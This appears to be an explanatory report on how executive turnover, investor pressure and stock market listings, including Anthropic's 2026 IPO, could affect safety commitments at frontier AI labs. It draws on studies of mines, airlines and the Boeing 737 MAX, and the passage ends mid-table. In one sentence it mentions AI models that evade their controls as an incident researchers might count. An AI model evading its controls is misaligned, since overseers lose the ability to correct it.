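# Corporate governance risks at frontier AI labs: executive turnover, investor scepticism and the effect of stock market listings on safety commitments

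## Background: the companies, their legal forms and what a stock market listing involves

Frontier labs are companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Google and Meta build comparable models inside much larger businesses. All of them have published promises to test their most capable models and to hold a model back if the tests go badly enough. The younger companies spend more on chips and data centres than their sales can cover, so they need outside investors.

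In 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. OpenAI prepared to do the same that year but postponed the sale. The worry is that a company with impatient shareholders, or with leaders who quarrel and leave, will keep its safety promises less faithfully.

### The labs and their owners

According to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), a group of former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, was on a path to develop AI safely. Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive, and the company launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two companies have competed closely ever since, so each must consider the other when it thinks about slowing down.

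OpenAI is still private. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints its board. Anthropic listed its own shares on 19 November 2026. The other three labs are part of listed groups. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have been listed for many years and earn most of their revenue from advertising, while xAI was listed as part of SpaceX. This is why *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) calls Anthropic the first frontier lab to tap public markets, even though SpaceX had listed with xAI inside it five months earlier.

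The difference matters for safety decisions. Claude is Anthropic's main source of income, as WKNO notes, so delaying a Claude model affects most of what the company sells. Alphabet can use advertising revenue to cover income lost to a late model. But a lab inside a group answers to a parent company with other priorities, and outsiders can follow its finances only to the extent that the group reports them separately.

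### Promises with a price

A safety commitment is a public promise to test, restrict, delay or stop an AI system under stated conditions. Labs set out these commitments in frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own policy and can change it.

Many commitments, such as a promise to publish test results, take only a little staff time. A promise not to begin training a new model until security meets a certain standard is more expensive, because the company goes on paying for its engineers and data centres while competitors carry on. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei announced a delay of this kind at the end of November. Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of pre-training (the first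 and largest stage of training) from November to January. More than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects. Amodei described the delay of at least six weeks as substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

A company must still pay its bills during such a delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. These are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity, and a company must often pay under them even if it doesn't use the capacity. Safety promises that cost money to keep are the useful ones for judging whether money affects safety, since a company under financial strain has no reason to break a promise that costs nothing.

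### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a piece of ownership in a company that gives its holder a claim on profits and usually a vote. Shareholders elect the company's directors but do not run the company themselves. The directors form the board, which appoints the chief executive, can dismiss him or her, and approves the largest decisions. Whether a chief executive can override a safety commitment, or investors can force one to, therefore depends partly on who elects the board.

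A company can issue classes of shares with different voting rights. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes ordinary Class A shares with one vote each, Class N shares with no vote except where the law requires one, and special classes that let a trust elect most of the directors and give the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. This makes Anthropic a controlled company, meaning that a single holder or group can elect most of its directors. The exchange exempts such companies from some of its rules on board independence.

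Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company work, broadly, for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The legal form lets directors give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much, and a board that chose profit in a particular case could also say that it had balanced these interests. Investors may still value the shares lower because of the legal form. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised that possibility the day after Anthropic first announced its IPO plans.

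### How a company lists its shares

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the process. Anthropic's IPO took just under six months from the first draft to the first trade.

**Confidential draft.** The company sends the SEC a draft of its registration statement, usually on Form S-1, without publishing it. Anthropic (2026) announced this step on 1 June, saying that it now had the option to go public after the SEC finished its review, and that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. It had not set a price or a number of shares. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI disclosed its own confidential draft on 8 June and added that "it may be a while". At this stage outsiders learn little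 more than that a draft exists, and the company is not committed to going public.

SEC staff review the draft and ask for corrections and additions. They check whether the company has told investors what they need to know. They do not judge whether the shares are a good purchase or the business is safe, so their review does not endorse a lab's safety policy. The cover of every prospectus warns that the SEC makes no such judgement, and Anthropic's adds that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

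Anthropic's draft was confidential, but by the end of September it had circulated among investors, and Reuters and other news organisations had seen it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Of the draft's 261 pages, 80 dealt with risks and fewer than 50 with business metrics. Some professional investors could therefore read the company's own list of risks about four weeks before the public could.

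**Public prospectus.** The prospectus is the disclosure document for the share offering and forms part of the registration statement. Anthropic made its first public filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still blank. Until the registration takes effect, the company cannot sell shares or accept offers to buy them, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. For outsiders, the prospectus is the largest single gain in information, because a private company can keep its accounts, main contracts and voting arrangements to itself, but a prospectus must disclose them, with legal penalties for false statements.

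Amendments add information to the original filing. An early one, which Rijo covered on 3 November, included third-quarter results (revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million) and new text on AI safety. Another, on 10 November, proposed offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Readers can compare the versions line by line to see how a lab's account of its own risks changed under scrutiny.

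**Meetings with investors.** Executives then present the company to fund managers in a roadshow, and the banks that organise the sale (the underwriters) collect orders. Smaller investors get a recorded version. Anthropic posted its recording on a public website alongside a letter from the founders. The video's eleven chapters include one on frontier and safety research, one on the company's approach to compute and one on its financial model.

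Investors have more influence at this step than at any other, because the company does not have their money yet. They can ask for a lower price or decline to buy, but this gives them less leverage when many others want the shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that demand for Anthropic's offering was nearly seven times the number of shares available, and that bankers warned prospective buyers that existing backers would come first. An investor who thought Anthropic spent too much or too little on safety would have little leverage in that position. A lab with weak demand would have to take such objections more seriously.

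On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the range (Anthropic, 2026). It also enlarged the sale to 980 million shares. The company sold about 956 million of these, and existing holders sold the rest.

The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Since then, buyers and sellers have traded with one another, and the company receives no money from those trades. A falling share price does not reduce the company's cash, but the company would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount later, and employees' holdings would be worth less.

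The sale closed a day later. Press accounts give different totals for it, depending on which shares they count. The first 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The underwriters then used their option on a further 147 million, which raised the gross total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before costs. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had separately bought $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price, bringing the combined total to $119.5 billion. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and Google, which also competes with Anthropic.

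A **lock-up** is an agreement by existing holders not to sell their shares for a period after the IPO, customarily 180 days according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, citing the prospectus, lists up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, roughly 1.6 billion within 76 days, and up to 1.7 billion more on the second full trading day after the company publishes its 2026 results. Those who can sell in the first window include officers, directors other than the founders, and current and former employees. SpaceX also staggered its releases, and the first, in August, more than doubled the number of its shares in public hands.

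Some of the people who decide or advise on whether a model is ready may be waiting for a known date when they can first sell their shares. If personal finances affect safety decisions, the weeks before that date are a sensible time to look for signs of it.

**Regular reports.** A listed company publishes results every quarter, and its senior officers must report their own dealings in its shares. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, reported in a *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) that on 27 November he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each. He sold them the same day at average prices of about $90 and $92, for about $75 million. He kept a further 2 million shares or share units and options on another 11 million. A month earlier, outsiders would not have learned of the sale. An executive may make such a sale to pay a tax bill as easily as out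 of doubt about the company.

### Financing events since 2025

A company can halt a listing at any point before pricing, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By mid-September it was seeking money from private investors instead (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*), and in late September *OpenAI Seeks $30 Billion Funding At $1.4 Trillion Valuation* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described the IPO as postponed. Altman linked the decision to safety, though OpenAI's finances suggest other possible reasons.

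That private round has since shrunk. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported on 1 December that OpenAI had cut its target and given investors more time, and now aimed to list in the first half of 2027. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026) still described the round as open two days later. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report from the same week, refers to the valuation as that of OpenAI's "latest financing". This wording suggests that the round had closed, but it is safer to assume that it had not.

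The valuations below are what investors' terms implied for the whole company.

| Date | Company | Event | Amount and valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Private round | Up to $40bn at $300bn | Company announcement |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Private round (Series F) | $13bn at $183bn | Company announcement |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Private round (Series G) | $30bn at $380bn | Company announcement |
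| March 2026 | OpenAI | Private round | $122bn at $852bn | finanzen.at |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Private round (Series H) | $65bn at $965bn | Anthropic |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic | Confidential draft | None set | Anthropic |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI | Statement on its confidential draft | None set | AllMind |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX | Final prospectus for its IPO | $75.0bn, or $86.25bn with the underwriters' option, at $1.765tn | AllMind |
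| September 2026 | OpenAI | IPO postponed, private round sought | At least $30bn at about $1.4tn | Free Press Journal |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Public filing | Left blank | Anthropic |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | First trading day | $93.5bn, plus $26.0bn placed privately, at about $1.5tn | Anthropic; Mascarenhas and Lipschultz |
| 1 December 2026 | OpenAI | Private round reduced, still open | Up to $20bn at $1.25tn | Exame |

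Anthropic's shares fell below the issue price within a week but stood about 40% above it on 3 December, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic plant KI-Labor*. The next lock-up release, on 15 December, covers up to 303 million shares (finanzen.at, *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?*, 2026).

### The question in testable form

General claims that money corrupts safety are as hard to check as general assurances that it does not. It is more useful to ask whether a company would have made a specific safety decision, such as a delay, a release or a change to a written policy, under less financial pressure or with steadier management.

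One way to study whether the need to raise money affects a lab's decisions is to compare those it made shortly before a financing event with those it made at quieter times. However, models grow more capable from one quarter to the next, so a later decision may be stricter because the danger is greater. Another way is to compare two labs that found a similar problem in a model when only one of them needed money, though the labs will also differ in many other ways. Internal records can help too, if they show the reasons people gave before they knew how things would turn out.

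Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began to trade. The $91.6 billion of new money may have allowed a delay that the company could not have afforded in the spring. The money may also have made no difference, since Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown well before the listing. The announcement does not settle the question, which depends on when management decided. If it decided before 18 November, Anthropic accepted the delay while investors could still withdraw their orders; if it decided later, the company already had the cash or was almost certain to receive it.

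## How financial pressure could weaken safety, and what studies of other industries found

Whether the IPO money made Anthropic's training delay easier depends on how finance affects safety decisions in general. Economists have described several ways financial pressure can make a company careless, and other ways investors' money or attention can make it more careful. Researchers have tested many of these ideas in factories, coal mines and airlines, where accidents happen often enough to measure.

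### Why a company might take too little care

A company that delays a product bears the cost of the delay, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A court may order the developer to pay compensation, and customers may leave, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns. Private companies face this incentive too, but their owners can choose to give up profit for the sake of strangers. Outside shareholders may be less willing to do so.

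The way a company rewards its staff can make the problem worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. In the simplest version, where an hour on either task is equally tiring, even a small bonus leads the employee to neglect the unmeasured task entirely, and a fixed salary works better. At a lab, revenue and release dates are easy to measure, but how well staff test for safety is harder to judge, because a tester who finds nothing wrong may have searched well or badly. Strong rewards for growth could therefore damage testing even if managers want both.

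In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), Jeremy Stein explained why managers might favour short-term results even when investors understand what they are doing. Investors cannot observe a company's long-run prospects, so they estimate them from current earnings. A manager who cares about today's share price can raise those earnings at the expense of later ones, for example by cutting maintenance. Investors expect this and discount the reported figure. But if one manager stops doing this, the company's earnings come in below expectations and investors take that as bad news about the business. So managers continue, although shareholders would be better off if all managers stopped.

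A shortage of cash can weaken safety even at a company whose managers and owners care about the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending pays off slowly and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to justify the spending to investors. A company short of cash may turn down safety measures that would eventually pay for themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

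Finally, a company may lose the people who would have objected. Managers who decide on a release depend on specialists to tell them what could go wrong. If those specialists have resigned, or fear dismissal, the managers may approve something dangerous without realising it.

### How investors' money and attention might help

A listing could also make a company safer. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) give theoretical arguments for and against this before testing them on coal mines. A listed company can raise money more easily, so it has less need to cut safety spending in a bad year. It must also disclose more, and the press watches it more closely. On the other hand, its shareholders usually own many other companies and can tolerate a disaster at one of them, while the owner of a private mine may live next to the miners.

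Some evidence suggests that disclosure improves safety. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. Gilje and Wittry describe a 2017 study by Christensen and co-authors, which found that safety then improved and productivity fell at the affected mines. The mine regulator publishes such data anyway, so reporting it to investors seems to have had an additional effect.

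An accident can also destroy share value, which gives shareholders a financial reason to want safety. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value, relative to its assets, was about 6.1% lower when its injury rate in the previous year was one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) higher. They could not rule out that bad management caused both the injuries and the lower value. The threat of such a loss also motivates only managers who think an accident is possible and expect to be there when it happens.

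### A worked example: four more weeks of testing

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lab has finished a model and its safety testers ask for four more weeks. Waiting would cost the company $1.2 billion in lost margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) and cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost $200 billion in total, of which the company would bear $50 billion in losses such as compensation and lost business.

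If the company waits, it avoids an expected loss of 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the $1.2 billion it would give up by waiting, so it releases the model. Society as a whole would avoid an expected loss of 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, and would be better off if the company waited.

More generally, let C be the cost of waiting, Δp the reduction in the probability of an accident, L the company's loss if the accident happens and H the total harm. The company waits if Δp × L is greater than C, but waiting is better for society if Δp × H is greater than C. With the figures above, four weeks of testing would be worthwhile for society if it cut the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points, but the company would wait only if it cut the risk by more than 2.4 points. If the reduction is between 0.6 and 2.4 points, a well-informed company acting in its shareholders' interests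 won't wait, even though society would be better off if it did. The example counts the company's lost margin as a loss to society too. If customers buy from a rival instead, society loses less and the case for waiting is stronger, provided that the rival's model is no more dangerous.

The company might also owe $5 billion for computing capacity at the end of the four weeks. If it has ample cash, it would pay this bill whether or not it waited, so the bill would not change the comparison. Large compute commitments alone therefore do not show that a lab has a reason to rush.

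The answer changes when the company might default. Suppose the extra testing would cut the risk by three percentage points, saving an expected $1.5 billion at a cost of $1.2 billion. A company with ample cash would wait. But this company has only $4 billion in the bank and a $5 billion bill to pay. If it releases the model, the extra $1.2 billion in margin brings its cash to $5.2 billion and it can pay the bill. If it waits, it is $1 billion short. Unless someone lends it the difference, its creditors take over and the shareholders lose their whole stake, here worth $50 billion.

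Debt can also reduce what shareholders stand to lose in an accident. If past borrowing has left them with a stake of only $10 billion, they can lose no more than that, and creditors and victims bear the rest of the loss. The shareholders' expected saving from waiting then falls to $0.3 billion.

| Company's position | Cut in risk | Shareholders' expected saving | Their cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
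| Ample cash | 1 point | $0.5bn | $1.2bn | Release |
| Ample cash | 3 points | $1.5bn | $1.2bn | Wait |
| Ample cash, $5bn bill | 3 points | $1.5bn | $1.2bn | Wait |
| $4bn cash, $5bn bill, no lender | 3 points | $1.5bn | $50bn | Release |
| Ample cash, but a stake of only $10bn | 3 points | $0.3bn | $1.2bn | Release |

A successful IPO would rescue the company in the fourth row, but it would not stop the company in the first row, which has plenty of money, from releasing too early.

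### Evidence on cash, debt and profits

Cohn and Wardlaw tested the cash explanation with injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from 2002 to 2009. Their sample covered 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. These figures come from comparing each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between workplaces such as a steelworks and an office. The same comparison showed no relationship between injuries and the amount of cash a company held.

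Companies that borrow more may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax holiday after 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis that began in 2007 left less cash at companies whose loans happened to be due. Changes in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses. In each case injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash, changing by about 8% to 12% for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

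None of the three tests is conclusive alone. The oil test included only 19 companies, and in the crisis test, injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, the tax-holiday result was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. But the tests used three unrelated events, and the agreement between their results is more persuasive than any single estimate.

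In contrast, an older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw attribute the difference to that study's small sample and its use of inspectors' findings instead of injuries, since a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means the result depends partly on how researchers measure safety.

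*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) looks at companies that broke a covenant, a condition attached to a loan. A breach lets the lender demand changes, and the paper links the resulting pressure to cut costs with more injuries and illness among ordinary employees. The terms on which an AI lab borrows could therefore matter as much for safety as the amount.

Airlines are a closer comparison in one respect, because a crash harms customers as well as staff. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was on average 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant about 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own past,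 so differences between well-run and badly run airlines do not fully explain it.

The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. The largest may have had easier access to money, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may have supervised them more closely, but the data could not show which. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a 1997 study by Dionne and co-authors, which found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets. That fits the worked example, where obligations change the decision only when default is a real possibility.

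Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found a different pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If this is right, the risk is highest when a company is close enough to its target that a small saving could decide whether it gets there. A company in deep trouble may have stopped trying to reach the target.

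### Evidence on earnings targets

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found something similar outside aviation. Stock analysts publish earnings forecasts, and a company's share price can fall sharply if the company misses them even slightly. Caskey and Ozel matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 companies. They compared companies that met or just beat the forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably.

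OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that only just met their benchmarks, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12%. Injuries were more common where the companies that only just met their benchmarks had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where their employees produced more, which suggests they worked faster or longer.

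*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised an employer's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. In each setting, an injury had a more immediate cost or someone had the power to object. The study cannot prove that the targets caused the injuries, but any other explanation would also have to account for these differences.

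Stock market attention does not always harm safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This finding and Caskey and Ozel's can both be true. Analysts may ask useful questions all year, while managers may be tempted to cut back on safety in the few weeks when the company is about to miss the analysts' forecast.

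### Evidence on listing itself

Gilje and Wittry's study of coal mines comes closest to testing whether a stock market listing makes a company less safe. They followed 4,257 American mines, some of which changed hands between private and listed owners or belonged to a company that went public. Comparing the same mine under private and listed ownership holds constant its geology and much of its technology.

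Under a listed owner, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while those they thought likely to cause one did not rise significantly. Deaths per mine per year rose by more than four times the sample average of 0.022, but deaths are so rare that this estimate is fragile. Output per hour of work rose by 13.2%. The rise in violations occurred mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains, and in years when the coal price was falling and managers were under the most pressure to show shareholders good results. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed owners took more of the risks that seldom lead to accidents, but were no more reckless about obvious dangers.

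This is the most worrying result in the literature for AI, because the harms that safety commitments are meant to prevent are also improbable and severe. However, it comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and the mines it studied have very different owners from AI labs. The paper also points to close supervision as a remedy. When the regulator closed or moved inspection offices so that inspectors were farther away, violations rose at the listed mines but not at the private ones, which suggests that having inspectors nearby had restrained the listed mines' owners.

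Buyouts that take listed companies private provide the opposite test. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examined 244 buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. Over the following four years, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% compared with similar workplaces. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer injuries. Buyouts usually add debt, which by Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier findings should have made injuries more common, so whatever improved safety must have outweighed the effect of the debt.

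Relief from stock market pressure is one possible reason injuries fell after the buyouts. In an earlier version of the study, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, and they linked the improvement at listed companies to less pressure for short-term results. In the later version, they call any such conclusion speculative. Executives they interviewed described closer monitoring and a renewed focus on the main business, which new owners could bring to any company, listed or not. The buyout firms also had a reason to care about safety, because companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to go public again.

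The best evidence that listing itself changes a company concerns research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. NBC Chicago puts the sample at nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with. To account for this, Bernstein used Nasdaq movements in the two months after filing, because more companies withdraw when the market falls, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their research.

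Going public reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by 40% over five years, measured by how often later patents cited them. Bernstein (2011), an earlier version of the study, put the fall at 50%. The number of patents did not change. Key inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less original work. The companies partly compensated by hiring new inventors and buying other firms, and acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios. VentureBeat's *IP-uh-o going public kills the start-up magic decreasing innovation by 40* adds that research declined less where the chief executive also chaired the board. Bernstein attributed this to a greater ability to resist quarterly pressure.

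The result is about research, and its implications for safety at an AI lab could be good or bad. Safety research with no obvious product might suffer like other unconventional projects, but a more cautious company might also attempt fewer dangerous things. The loss of inventors is easier to apply to AI labs, because they rely on a small number of specialists to recognise a dangerous model.

Researchers could also apply Bernstein's method by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which postponed its IPO, but two companies are too few to separate the effect of listing from the effects of other differences between them.

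The effect of losing people who object is harder to study than the effect of losing inventors, but there is evidence on what happens when employees can object more safely. American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied states that began to forbid dismissal for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of the rule explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The study concerns dismissal, whereas safety specialists at AI labs often resign, but in both cases the company has fewer people who will speak up.

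### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner in service since the 1960s. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false sensor reading set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a detailed account based on internal company records. It listed production pressure among the main causes for concern.

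Boeing needed a quick answer to Airbus, which had launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. It told airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the new one, and agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines if they did need it. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a small change. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a concern that describing it as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The contract put a figure on the cost of training but not on the risk from MCAS, which is the kind of imbalance that Holmström and Milgrom described.

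Some employees objected, and others felt unable to. The FAA had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing engineers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and asked him to stop the production line. Boeing, which was raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month, kept the line running. Stopping it would not have fixed the design fault in MCAS, so Pierson's warning is better evidence of how Boeing treated objections than of why the aircraft crashed.

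After the first crash, the FAA faced a decision much like the one in the worked example. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fault could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months later. An outside regulator can also decide not to wait for a fix, even when its own risk estimate is alarming.

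Boeing earned more than $10 billion in 2018 and was not short of cash, so its case gives little support to the cash explanation. The case also shows the limits of the threat to share value as a deterrent. By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding of the aircraft to cost it more than $18 billion, and its shareholders later sued the directors. A loss of that size should be enough to deter managers, but only if they believe that such an accident might happen. Airbus was a listed company in the same market and had no comparable disaster, so neither competition nor a listing is enough to explain what Boeing did.

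Boeing's factory problems continued after it fixed the 737 MAX's design fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off because workers had not refitted four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. The FAA then limited production to 38 aircraft a month until quality improved, which removed the incentive to build faster rather than relying on managers to resist it.

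### What carries over to AI

All of the statistical studies depend on counting incidents. Even in aviation, Rose found fatal accidents too rare for precise estimates and relied mainly on total accidents, including non-fatal ones. No one can count catastrophic AI accidents this way, and there are only a few frontier labs to compare. Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as security breaches or models that evade their controls. But Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, and labs that disclose many failures may likewise be the ones that look hardest for them.

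Workplace injuries also differ from AI accidents in who is harmed. Employees can demand higher pay for dangerous work, join a union or claim compensation, all of which make injuries expensive for the employer. Most possible victims of an AI accident have no contract with the lab. Caskey and Ozel found that earnings targets had a weaker effect where injuries cost the employer more, so one might expect a stronger effect in AI. Differences in regulation suggest the same. American law requires at least four inspections a year of every underground coal mine, while many of the labs' commitments are policies they wrote themselves.

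Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Most injuries result from many small decisions that no one outside the company notices, such as skipping a repair or keeping tired workers on shift. Releasing a major AI model is a single decision that senior managers, employees and the press all watch. Financial pressure is therefore more likely to affect less visible parts of the process, such as how many days are allowed for testing or who is assigned to it. Safety specialists at labs can also find other jobs more easily than most factory workers, which weakens the threat of dismissal but also makes it easier for them to resign.

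### What each mechanism predicts

The table gives one observable prediction for each mechanism. Confirming a prediction would not by itself prove the mechanism, since more capable models may also call for more care.

| Mechanism | Prediction about AI labs |
|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Labs respond faster to risks that threaten their own customers than to equally serious risks to the public |
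| Rewards for what is measured | Testing periods shrink before major releases, and vague commitments slip sooner than those with dates or figures |
| Short-term pressure from the market | Listed labs delay fewer models when revenue is just below forecasts |
| Shortage of cash | Labs delay fewer models as cash runs down and more after they raise money |
| Loss of people who object | Safety decisions weaken after senior specialists leave, even if finances have not changed |
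| New disclosure duties | Labs tighten their procedures when they must describe failures to investors |
| Loss of share value | Share prices fall after serious incidents, and labs then adopt stricter controls |

Two of these apply to Anthropic's listing, with opposite effects. The listing brought in a great deal of cash, which should make delays easier, but it also exposed the company to quarterly forecasts, which should make them harder. The training delay fits the cash prediction, but Anthropic announced it before reporting any quarterly results as a listed company, so the pressure that Stein described had hardly begun. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts a costly delay in a quarter when it is about to miss its forecast.

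## Charters and prospectuses: who can overrule management

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to delay a model's release in a quarter when the company is about to miss its forecast, and many shareholders object. The shareholders can stop the delay only if they have the votes to replace directors and the new directors then overrule the chief executive. How many votes they have depends on the company's charter, the founding legal document that sets the rights of each class of shares. Outside investors have little power over management at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, but the three companies differ in who does have it.

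### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has largely separated voting rights from claims on profits. Its final prospectus (Form 424B4), dated 18 November 2026, describes five classes of shares, three of which exist only to distribute votes. The table is based on accounts of Anthropic's filings in NDTV Profit and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
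|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
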